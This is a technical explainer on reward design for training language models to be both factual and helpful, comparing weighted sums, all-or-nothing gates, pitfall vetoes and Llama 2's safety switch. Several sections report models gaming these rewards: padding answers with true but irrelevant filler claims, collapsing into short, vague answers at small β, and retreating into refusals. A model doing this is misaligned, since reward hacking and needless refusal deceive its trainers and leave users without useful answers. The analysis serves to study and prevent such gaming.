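# Rewards in which factual errors limit the credit for helpfulness: gates, caps, priority orderings and constraints

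## Helpfulness, fact-checking and the weighted sum

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A model's answer to a request for a biography or an explanation of credit card interest may contain dozens of factual statements, some of them false. Developers call the false ones hallucinations. One way to reduce them is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an automatic procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

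A good answer has to be both true and useful, but these aims conflict because the safest way to avoid errors is to say very little. The reward therefore needs to cover both factuality and helpfulness, and developers usually add a score for each with fixed weights. Under this weighted sum, enough helpfulness makes up for a false statement. Other rules, used in the same training set-up, restrict that exchange. A gate multiplies helpfulness by a factuality signal. Under a cap, each error found lowers the highest reward the answer can earn. A priority ordering compares answers on factuality first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. Constrained training limits the average amount of error and adjusts the penalty until the model meets the limit.

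### From a prompt to two scores

During training, the model samples several complete answers to a prompt. Because sampling is random, the answers differ in length, detail and number of mistakes. Each answer then needs a factuality score and a helpfulness score.

A long answer is rarely true or false as a whole, so fact-checking starts by splitting it into claims, single statements that a checker can compare with evidence. "The hospital, founded in 1736 as an almshouse, stands on First Avenue" contains at least two claims. A language model usually does the splitting, and it also has to rewrite sentences such as "It expanded later" so that each claim makes sense by itself. In the training pipeline that *Thomson* (2026) describes, a model extracts claims from whole paragraphs and rewrites each to stand alone. This takes several model calls per answer, so the pipeline extracts the claims once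 and reuses them for every reward that needs them.

The verifier is the automatic fact-checker, usually a language model with retrieved documents, that marks claims or whole answers as correct or wrong. Much of the work on long answers uses a tool called VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims, searches the web for each and asks a model whether the results support it. The original version takes about two minutes per answer, which is far too slow when training produces thousands of answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reduced this to under five seconds by sending the requests in parallel to a pool of models on 32 graphics processors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, checked the untrained model's claims against Wikipedia in advance and trained a small model on the verdicts, so that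 no search is needed during training.

The helpfulness reward, h, scores how well an answer serves the user, here on a scale from 0 to 1. It comes from a preference model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, or from a language model acting as a judge. It is the more subjective of the two measurements. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which concerns customer support agents, notes that people struggle to label helpfulness consistently because several answers can be acceptable. Helpfulness still has to be rewarded, since a correct but incomplete answer sends the customer to a human operator anyway. When the reward in that work combined coverage of verified content with precision (the share of claims that evidence supports), the agent gave more substantive answers but also hallucinated more than under precision alone.

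### How training uses the reward

Most of the work discussed here uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt. An answer's group advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also divide this difference by the group's standard deviation, as the original algorithm does, while Chen and colleagues do not. Training raises the probability of an answer's tokens if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Only reward differences within the group matter, so if every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

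A model that chases reward without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the trained model's output distribution away from that of a reference model. The reference is usually the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) explains. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over answers that the trained model samples, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. Training then maximizes

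average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the charge.

This objective has an exact solution. Take any two answers and suppose that the model could shift a little probability from one to the other. At the best distribution no such shift can help, which requires the quantity

reward − β × log(trained probability / reference probability)

to have the same value for every answer. Solving for the trained probability gives the KL-regularized optimum:

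trained probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β).

*EXACT* (2026) sets out the full proof and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023), although *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same exponential form back to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory. A reward advantage of β multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7. When β is small, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-reward answers that the reference model can produce. Real training only approximates this, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because nobody can list every possible answer. Each training step instead samples some answers and uses their rewards to adjust the model slightly. The formula still shows where a given reward leads if training runs long enough.

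### Two kinds of verifier mistake

A verifier can mark a true claim as wrong, which is a false alarm, or let a false claim pass, which is a missed error. Research on verifiable rewards, where a program checks something like the final answer to a maths problem, uses different terms. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it a false negative when the checker rejects a correct answer (our false alarm) and a false positive when it accepts an incorrect one (our missed error).

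In long answers, the verifier can raise a false alarm when its search finds no evidence for a true claim, such as one about an obscure person. It then gives that claim the same label as a false one, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. The reward depends only on the verifier's labels, so any rule penalizes the claims labeled as errors, which may differ from the claims that are actually false.

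### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose that a model samples four answers to one prompt, and suppose for now that the verifier makes no mistakes. Answer A is solid and free of errors. Answer B is fuller and a little more useful, but two of its claims are false. Answer C is short and safe, and D is a refusal. The simplest weighted sum subtracts a fixed amount w for each error:

reward = h − w × number of errors.

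| Answer | Claims | Errors | h | Reward at w = 0.05 | Reward at w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 24 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Answer B scores 0.15 higher than answer A on helpfulness but has two more errors, so the two tie when the penalty per error, w, is 0.15 / 2 = 0.075. B therefore ranks first at w = 0.05, and A ranks first at w = 0.10.

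The error penalty is how much helpfulness reward an answer loses for one more factual error under a given rule. In this sum it is always w, whether the error is the first or the tenth and whether the answer is excellent or poor. An answer with k errors therefore beats an error-free one whenever its helpfulness is higher by more than k × w, so extra helpfulness can make up for errors, limited only by the scale of h. At w = 0.10, an answer with one error outranks A if its h is above 0.90, but an answer with two errors would need an h above the maximum of 1. If w is above 0.20, no answer with an error can outrank A, but an answer with one error and an h of 0.80 still outranks C until w reaches 0.35. Only a w above 1, the whole range of h, prevents extra helpfulness from ever making up for an error. The refusal overtakes B well before that, at w = 0.425.

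Training responds to how far each answer's reward is from the group's mean, as well as to the ranking. At w = 0.10 the mean reward is 0.525, so A has an advantage of +0.275 and B one of +0.225. B scores lower than A, but training still makes B more likely because C and D lower the mean. B's advantage turns negative only when w exceeds 0.25, more than three times the value at which A and B tie. If a developer sets w just high enough for the accurate answer to score higher, training will still reinforce the inaccurate one as long as the model also samples weak answers.

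The change is also gradual in the KL-regularized optimum. If the reference model gives the four answers equal probability and β is 0.1, then at w = 0.05 the trained model gives B about 62 per cent and A about 37 per cent. At w = 0.10 these figures are almost exactly reversed. Each further error multiplies an answer's probability by exp(−w/β), so the effect of the error penalty depends on the size of w relative to β. With β at 0.02, the favoured answer would be about twelve times as likely as the other at each of these values of w.

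### A sum of precision, detail and relevance

Published weighted sums are more elaborate than h − w × errors. Li and Ng give one point for a correct final answer and add the average score of the reasoning steps. Each step scores +1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. Li, Wang and colleagues combine three factuality terms whose weights add up to one, then add a tenth of a preference model's score and terms for length and format.

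The best-documented case for long answers is the reward of Chen and colleagues, who work at Meta. Let T be the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from an answer and F the number it finds supported. The reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × win,

and an answer that breaks the required format, a reasoning section followed by the answer proper, gets −1 instead.

F / (T + 1) is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. Precision alone would encourage a model to say little, since stating one correct fact is far easier than stating fifty. The logarithm therefore gives credit for each supported claim, in diminishing amounts. But neither precision nor detail depends on the question, so a model could score very well by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to everything. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version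 of this in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The last term is meant to prevent this. In it, "Win" equals 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, first on about 3,000 example answers and then with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts, sampling four answers to each. Across six benchmarks of long factual answers, the average share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0 to 31.9 per cent, while the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. A separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 54.4 per cent of comparisons, so helpfulness had not suffered on average,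 although the trained model was preferred in only 47.1 per cent of comparisons on one benchmark.

The reward accounts for only part of that gain, because the first stage, which only trained the model to imitate the most precise of several sampled answers, produced 10.9 of the 23.1 points. An alternative second stage, which trained the model on fixed pairs of more and less precise answers, nearly matched GRPO on precision (67.8 per cent against 68.1), but its answers won only 37.8 per cent of comparisons with the original model. Compared with that alternative, online training with the combined reward mostly improved usefulness and detail.

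Chen and colleagues also varied the weights, which is the most informative part of their work for anyone designing such a sum.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
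| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All terms | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All terms, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The headline model is the one with λ = 0, so it has no detail term. Adding detail without relevance produced the best precision and the most supported claims of any run up to that point, but also the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both precision and the number of supported claims. In the last row, precision is only about a point below the headline model's, yet each answer contains 17.0 unsupported claims instead of 10.8. Because precision is a ratio, it barely changes when unsupported and supported claims increase together.

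The ratio also makes the penalty for an error depend on the answer's length. Turning one true claim into a false one lowers the ratio by 1/25, or 0.04, in an answer of 24 claims, and by 1/7, or about 0.14, in an answer of six. With the headline weights, precision contributes about 0.95 for A and 0.88 for B, of the four answers above. If both win their comparison with the original model, or both lose it, A comes first. If only B wins, its extra 0.1 puts it ahead at 0.98, despite its false claims. C, with six claims that are all true, gets 0.86 from precision and so falls below B even before relevance is counted. The 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero also gives longer answers a small bonus.

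Results from other groups are mixed. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used the VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method. A score that balances precision against the number of supported claims rose from 61.5 to 68.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 on Qwen3-14B, but fell by about half a point on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The Llama gain supports Chen and colleagues' result on the model they used, but the Qwen figures give little reason to expect similar gains on other models.

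Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, examined what the helpfulness terms measure. They kept the detail and relevance terms at weights of 0.1 but replaced precision with a stricter signal, worth 1 if an answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. For each question, they also wrote a checklist of points that a full answer should cover. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this sum raised the share of fully supported answers from 21 to 50 per cent, but checklist coverage fell from 0.36 to 0.22 and the number of claims per answer from 19.4 to 8.9. A different sum, with weights of 0.5 on factual support, 0.4 on checklist coverage and 0.1 on relevance, raised coverage to 0.46, with 38 per cent of answers fully supported. They explain the loss of coverage under the first sum by saying that a count of true sentences and an overall preference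 give the model no information about which content is missing. Part of the drop in coverage and claims must come from the strict factuality signal, so this is weaker evidence against Chen and colleagues' exact formula than against generic stand-ins for helpfulness.

### True claims that do not answer the question

The relevance term was meant to close the loophole that the Leon Wildes answer exposed, but its weight of 0.1 can be too small to do so. An answer with ten claims, five of them supported, has a precision term of 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten true generalities raises the term to 15/21, or 0.71. The answer gains 0.26 from this padding and loses at most 0.1 if it fails the relevance comparison.

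Amatya and colleagues examined this in practice in October 2026. They rebuilt five published methods for making language models more factual, including Chen and colleagues', and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then scored long answers to 495 requests for biographies and 253 other fact-seeking prompts with VeriScore, and used a language model to label which claims were relevant to the prompt. They use the term "filler claim" for a claim that is true but does not address the prompt.

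Under Chen and colleagues' reward, filler claims appeared in 36 per cent of biography answers, and answers with more of them had a higher mean reward. The relevance term did little to offset this. The judge preferred the trained model's answer in about a third of cases, so the term contributed about 0.03 to a mean reward near 0.3. In a first training run, which left out the relevance term by mistake, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, described what garden designers do in general, and scored 0.93 on the precision term. Asked about a humorist named Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. In a second run with the full reward, reward again rose with the amount of filler.

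These figures show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training on it made the model produce more. Filler appeared in 178 to 223 of 490 biography answers for each method that produces long answers, and Chen and colleagues' reward was at the bottom of that range, at 36 per cent. The untrained model also padded its answers. The relevance filter removed about 12 per cent of its supported claims on biographies and 20 per cent on the other prompts. After training with the full reward, the shares were 11 and 25 per cent, so only the results on the other prompts suggest that padding increased.

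The training run was also small. It lasted 400 steps, 11 per cent of the published amount, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. The reward barely changed, and precision on the shared benchmark stayed close to the untrained model's, at 34 against 35 per cent on biographies and 62 per cent for both on the other prompts. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that a run this short can't refute the published gains. Chen and colleagues' own comparison of reward weights is better evidence that optimization leads a model to pad. In that comparison, full training without a relevance term lowered the win rate to 36.9 per cent while the factuality numbers improved.

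Filler distorts evaluation as well as training. When Amatya and colleagues counted only relevant claims as correct, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the other prompts across the methods that write long answers. They treat these drops as upper bounds. Two members of the team labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, the automatic relevance labels were correct for 99 per cent of the claims kept but only 55 per cent of those removed. The same audit found VeriScore far more reliable when it accepts a claim than when it rejects one, so its more common mistake is wrongly rejecting a claim.

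In a weighted sum, a larger weight on relevance, μ, discourages filler but also lets helpfulness offset more errors. With μ at 0.3, the ten generalities in the example above would no longer make up for losing the comparison. But in an answer of 24 claims, winning the comparison makes up for two false claims when μ is 0.1 and for seven when it is 0.3, unless the judge detects the errors. Chen and colleagues warn that even the best language models cannot reliably assess the factuality of long answers.

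## All-or-nothing gates

Under a hard gate, extra helpfulness can't make up for an error. The answer earns its helpfulness reward only if the verifier finds no error in it:

reward = h if the verifier finds no error, otherwise 0.

Some versions give a failing answer a fixed low value, such as −1, instead of zero. The two rules compare as follows for the four answers in the earlier example, assuming the verifier makes no mistakes.

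| Answer | Errors | h | Weighted sum, w = 0.10 | Advantage | Hard gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.275 | 0.80 | +0.46 |
| B | 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.225 | 0 | −0.34 |
| C | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.075 | 0.45 | +0.11 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.425 | 0.10 | −0.24 |

The weighted sum already ranked A above B, but training on it would have made both more likely. Under the gate, B's reward falls below even the refusal's, giving B the most negative advantage in the group. Removing B's reward also lowers the group mean from 0.525 to about 0.34. C's advantage therefore changes from negative to positive, so training now reinforces this short, safe answer. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the four answers equal probability, the KL-regularized optimum gives A about 97 per cent, C about 3 per cent, and B and D less than 0.1 per cent each.

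### What the first and second errors cost

Under an all-or-nothing gate, the first error removes an answer's whole helpfulness reward, h. An excellent answer with an h of 0.95 loses 0.95, while a poor one with an h of 0.10 loses only 0.10. In the weighted sum, the error penalty is w for both. A developer may not want the penalty to shrink with h, because a wrong drug dose can do as much harm in a clumsy answer as in a polished one. Giving failing answers a negative reward sets a minimum penalty. If a failing answer earns −0.5, the first error lowers the reward by h + 0.5, which is never less than 0.5.

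Once an answer contains one false claim, further false claims don't lower its reward. B has two, and correcting one of them would leave its reward at zero. An answer with a single wrong date gets the same reward as one that is entirely invented. Greater accuracy still raises the average reward, because training changes how likely each claim is to be true. If each of 20 claims has an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, 12 per cent of answers pass. If that chance falls to 9 per cent, 15 per cent pass.

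The same reasoning shows when an extra claim is worth making. Suppose that an answer has helpfulness h and a probability P of being free of errors so far. The model could add a claim that is true with probability p and would raise helpfulness by d. The average reward changes from P × h to P × p × (h + d), so the claim pays only if

d > h × (1 − p) / p.

P cancels out, so the decision doesn't depend on how likely the rest of the answer is to contain an error. If an answer has an h of 0.80, a claim that is 95 per cent likely to be true has to add more than 0.042 to h, slightly more than the 0.04 that each of A's 20 claims contributes on average. Under the weighted sum with w = 0.10, it only has to add 0.005. A model trained with the gate should therefore leave out many claims that a model trained with the sum would include, and it should become more cautious as the answer becomes more helpful.

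### Why short answers pass more often

Each additional claim is another chance to fail the gate. With an independent error rate of 5 per cent per claim, a 20-claim answer passes 36 per cent of the time and a 6-claim answer 74 per cent. If the long answer has A's helpfulness of 0.80 and the short one has C's 0.45, their average rewards are 0.29 and 0.33. The short answer therefore scores higher on average, even though a long answer that passes receives nearly twice the reward of a short one that passes. The weighted sum at w = 0.10 reverses the ranking, with averages of 0.70 for the long answer and 0.42 for the short one.

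In this example, the long answer has the highest average reward when the error rate per claim is below about 4 per cent. The short answer does best from there up to about 22 per cent, and above that the refusal does, because it always earns 0.10. A gate therefore favours full answers on familiar subjects, where the model makes fewer errors, and refusals on obscure ones, even with no explicit instruction to refuse.

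Assuming that errors are independent exaggerates the effect, since real errors cluster. If half of the answers have an error rate of 10 per cent and the other half have none, the average is still 5 per cent, but 56 per cent of the 20-claim answers pass, compared with 36 per cent when every claim has the same independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

Shorter answers are also a good result if the model drops the right claims. Suppose 15 of the 20 claims are certain and each of the other five has a one-in-five chance of being false. The average error rate is again 5 per cent, and the answer passes 33 per cent of the time. If the model drops the five doubtful claims, the answer always passes and keeps three quarters of its content. But the gate does nothing to direct the cuts towards doubtful claims, and a model that can't tell which claims are doubtful can still raise its pass rate by saying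 less about everything.

### Groups in which every answer fails

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, and a group in which every answer fails has none. If 5 per cent of answers to a prompt pass, about 66 per cent of groups of eight contain no passing answer (0.95 to the power of eight). The developer still has to sample and check all eight answers, but every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty acts, pulling the model back towards the reference. Groups of 32 would reduce the share with no passing answer to 19 per cent, but would require four times as many answers per prompt.

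A pass rate of 5 per cent is optimistic for long answers. If errors are independent, a 20-claim answer reaches that rate only when the error rate per claim is about 14 per cent. The main model of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta still had about 32 per cent unsupported claims after training, and at that rate a 20-claim answer would pass about once in 2,200 attempts. Clustering of errors helps here too, because some prompts have pass rates far above the average. The model then learns mostly from prompts that it can already answer correctly some of the time, and learns least from those on which it invents the most claims.

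On those hard prompts, the one answer that passes will often be a refusal or something vague. How strongly training reinforces it depends on whether the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in a group of eight passes and earns h, while the other seven earn zero. Without the division, the passing answer's advantage is 0.875 × h, or about 0.09 for a refusal and 0.83 for an excellent answer. With the division, h cancels out and the advantage is about 2.6 for both. A lone refusal is then reinforced as strongly as a lone excellent answer, and the helpfulness reward matters only in groups with at least two passing answers.

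### What the KL penalty allows

A model can still give answers that earn zero reward. In the KL-regularized optimum, a passing answer is exp(h/β) times as likely as a failing one that was equally likely under the reference model. With β at 0.1, that factor is about 3,000 for answer A but only 2.7 for the refusal. If the model can't answer a question, and the reference model refuses it once in a thousand attempts and otherwise makes something up, the model at the optimum of the gated reward would still refuse less than 0.3 per cent of the time.

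If every passing answer instead earns 1, whatever its helpfulness, the factor is exp(1/β), about 22,000 at the same β, and the model refuses 96 per cent of the time. Rewarding passing answers for helpfulness therefore weakens the incentive against inventing facts when the honest alternative is unhelpful.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out this 0-or-1 case in full. If the reference model passes with probability a, the optimum passes with probability

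a × exp(1/β) / (1 − a + a × exp(1/β)).

The β needed to reach a given pass rate depends on how often the reference model already passes. A 90 per cent pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference passes 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with all failing answers removed and the passing ones kept in their original proportions. Of all the distributions that never fail, this is the closest to the reference in KL divergence.

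Filtering still changes the mix of lengths, because short answers pass the filter more often. If the reference model assigns equal probability to the 20-claim and 6-claim answers described above, the filtered model assigns 67 per cent to the short one.

Real networks may not reach the filtered model. Dymetman compares two models by the objective that training maximizes. Their scores differ by the difference in pass rate minus β times the difference in KL divergence from the reference. When β is 0.001, one extra percentage point of pass rate offsets 10 more units of divergence, which is a very large drift.

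Suppose the reference passes 5 per cent of the time, and the network can imitate the filtered model only well enough to pass 99 per cent of the time. A model that always passes could then score just as well by giving only stock answers that the reference gives once in 440,000 attempts. With β at 0.003, the reference would have to give those answers about once in 560 attempts. When β is small, a model can therefore score well by repeating a few safe outputs that nearly always pass.

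Dymetman demonstrates this collapse on a toy problem with sequences of three tokens, each from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, and the starting model passes about 35 per cent of the time. The trained model sees only the preceding token, so it can't see the first token when it chooses the last. At a β of 0.2 it puts 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at 0.1 it puts 97 per cent on one of them. Other models with the same restriction come much closer to the filtered model, but they score lower because they fail more often. He presents the extension to language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

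### Binary RAR

The best evidence on hard gates for long answers comes from a method without a helpfulness reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which is 1 if the verifier finds no factual contradiction in the answer and 0 otherwise. (The team, from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University, is separate from the Meta group behind the VeriScore reward.) A dull answer that passes earns as much as an excellent one, so the KL penalty, not the reward, has to protect helpfulness.

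The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 selected the prompts that call for checkable facts. For each one, the team searched the web in advance, using WildChat's existing answer as the query, and stored up to ten pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. During training, a keyword search selects the eight most relevant passages for each new answer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages together and looks for contradictions. Because this check doesn't split the answer into claims, it processes answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

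The verifier is instructed to count omissions as correct, along with statements that the passages neither confirm nor contradict. VeriScore treats such statements as unsupported. The lenient standard lets more errors through, but it probably keeps the gate from rejecting nearly everything. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote biographies with an average of 30 claims, about 21 of them incorrect by the team's stricter evaluation standard, so almost none would pass a gate that required support for every claim.

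Training used GRPO with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, usually for 2,000 steps, and divided advantages by the standard deviation. With a reward of 0 or 1, a group of answers provides no training signal if they all pass or all fail. Such groups were apparently common. Chen, Asai and colleagues did not use the binary reward to build imitation data or preference pairs, because too many prompts had answers whose rewards varied little.

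| Training of Qwen3-8B | Incorrect claims, long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Judge's quality score | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR reduced errors more than any alternative and left helpfulness almost unchanged, as measured by the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language-model judge compares answers to everyday requests with another model's answers. Training on VeriScore lowered that score by more than 12 points. Rewarding only a judge's assessment of quality increased the share of incorrect claims. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR reduced that share from 66.2 to 37.7 per cent, while VeriScore reduced it to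 46.9 per cent.

The improvement came mostly from dropping false claims, the useful kind of shortening described above. After training, the average biography contained 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The average biography still contained about five incorrect claims, even though the reward gave credit only to answers without errors. Some of these may be claims that the lenient verifier would pass, since the evaluation counted claims as correct only if they had positive support.

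On short questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know" when the prompt allowed it. It gave that answer to 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, which cover people and things of varying fame. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 44 fewer wrong answers and about two fewer right ones. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

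### The comparison with VeriScore

The gate did better than the graded reward in these results, but that graded reward was not the weighted sum that the Meta group recommends. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore signal as the percentage of correct claims, with no term for detail or relevance. The fall on AlpacaEval therefore looks like the loss of usefulness that the Meta group saw when it rewarded precision without relevance. Chen, Asai and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers had become more superficial and general, which fits this explanation.

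The baseline had other disadvantages. It checked each claim against the pages stored for the prompt instead of running a new search, so it could more easily mark a true but unexpected claim as unsupported. The team also stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit the damage to other abilities.

Binary RAR's lead on long answers is also uneven. It had a clearly lower rate of incorrect claims on biographies (45.8 per cent against 51.7), but the two were nearly equal (29.2 and 29.5) on WildHallucinations, which covers a wider range of subjects. The experiment shows that a whole-answer gate can beat a reward for the share of correct claims. It does not show whether a gate would beat a sum with a well-chosen relevance term on the same prompts and with the same verifier. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published factuality methods, none of which they could reproduce in full, but they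 did not include Binary RAR.

In one variant of the reward, the team made VeriScore binary, giving a reward of 1 when the score exceeded 0.5. Answers still became less useful, so a binary reward alone does not keep them useful. But this variant is hardly a gate on errors, since an answer could get the full reward with nearly half of its claims false. Another variant rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, and the model responded with true statements of little relevance.

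The most direct test of the gate kept the whole-answer verifier but had it give a score from 0 to 10 instead of a binary verdict. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier favoured, and the balance between accuracy and usefulness was worse. This supports an all-or-nothing verdict better than the VeriScore comparison does, because the type of verifier and the kind of evidence stayed the same. However, the result applies only to one verifier and to a score that measured confidence, which need not track the number of errors.

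### Collapse into short answers

The KL coefficient, β, had a large effect. In a test of different values, a β of 0.001 led the model to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. At 0.003 the answers remained informative. Dymetman's analysis predicts this kind of collapse for a small β, though here the few safe outputs are short answers rather than a single sequence. It is uncertain where the threshold lies, because the training details list 0.001 as the coefficient for the main Qwen3-8B run, which did not collapse.

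Early stopping may explain the difference. The team's rule was to end training when any ability test fell by more than 10 per cent. At a β of 0.001, exp(1/β) is so large that the exact optimum would almost never fail on the training prompts. The trained model still answered more than a quarter of PopQA questions wrongly, which suggests that training ended well before the optimum. So the stopping rule, as well as the KL penalty, probably protected helpfulness. The test scores were stable partly because the team chose when to stop, although the VeriScore run still lost 23 per cent of its AlpacaEval score.

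The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* claims as a theoretical result that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of answers without errors. This agrees with the formula for the optimum, which multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. But the guarantee covers only the proportions among passing answers, not the average length or usefulness of what the model writes, and an approximate optimizer can fail to achieve it altogether. The accompanying lay summary goes further and claims that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers, but the model trained at low β did cheat in this way.

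Rewards that favour refusals over mistakes have failed in a similar way elsewhere. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce KnowRL, a method for short questions that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Every run that used the published learning rate, or that skipped a preparatory stage of imitation training, collapsed into refusals. Binary RAR favours refusals even more, giving them the same reward as correct answers. A gate with h behind it handles refusals better when the group contains a better passing answer for comparison, because a refusal passes but scores only 0.10.

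### A veto for listed errors

A gate can also respond only to a short list of errors. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about seven criteria for each of some 50,000 training examples. Most are positive criteria, which describe something a good answer should contain, such as a value from a chart, and are weighted by importance. Others, labelled pitfalls, describe a likely hallucination or reasoning mistake. Half the reward is for a correct final answer, and half is for the weighted share of positive criteria met. If the judge confirms that the answer makes one of the pitfall errors, both halves become zero.

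An answer that is correct and meets 80 per cent of the weighted criteria earns 0.90, but a confirmed pitfall reduces this to 0. Missing a positive criterion only lowers the score, even when the criterion concerns what is visible in the image. Because the veto applies only to listed pitfalls, empty groups are less likely than under a gate that responds to every error, but unlisted mistakes don't trigger it. The judge receives the answer and one criterion at a time, without the image, so it can't detect an invented object unless a criterion covers it. Technical failures of the judge don't trigger the veto.

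On a set of general and academic image benchmarks, the model trained with the criteria averaged 68.0, compared with 66.3 for training on final answers alone. Tian and colleagues did not test the veto separately, so the gain could come entirely from the partial credit. The original Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 67.6 before this training, so most of the improvement recovered performance lost in an earlier fine-tuning stage.

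### Llama 2's switch to a safety score

An older design avoids giving every failing answer the same reward. For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model had trouble learning two aims that sometimes conflict. The combined reward was

safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15;
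helpfulness score, otherwise.

The tag marked prompts likely to draw out unsafe answers. On ordinary prompts the rule works as a gate, since an answer that scores below 0.15 on safety gets no credit for helpfulness. But the answer keeps its safety score, so one at 0.10 still gets a higher reward than one at 0.01, and training can favour the safer of two failing answers. Meta then converted each score to log-odds, the logarithm of score / (1 − score), which stretches differences near zero. The gap between 0.01 and 0.10 becomes 2.4, wider than the 1.4 between helpfulness scores of 0.50 and 0.80. Finally, Meta standardized the results and subtracted the KL penalty.

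The threshold caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set, though 89 per cent of the answers below it were unsafe. Above the threshold, the reward for answering an untagged prompt did not depend on safety. The formula can also lower the reward when an answer becomes safer. An unhelpful answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, but if a revision raises its safety score to 0.16, it earns its helpfulness score instead, which may be only 0.05.

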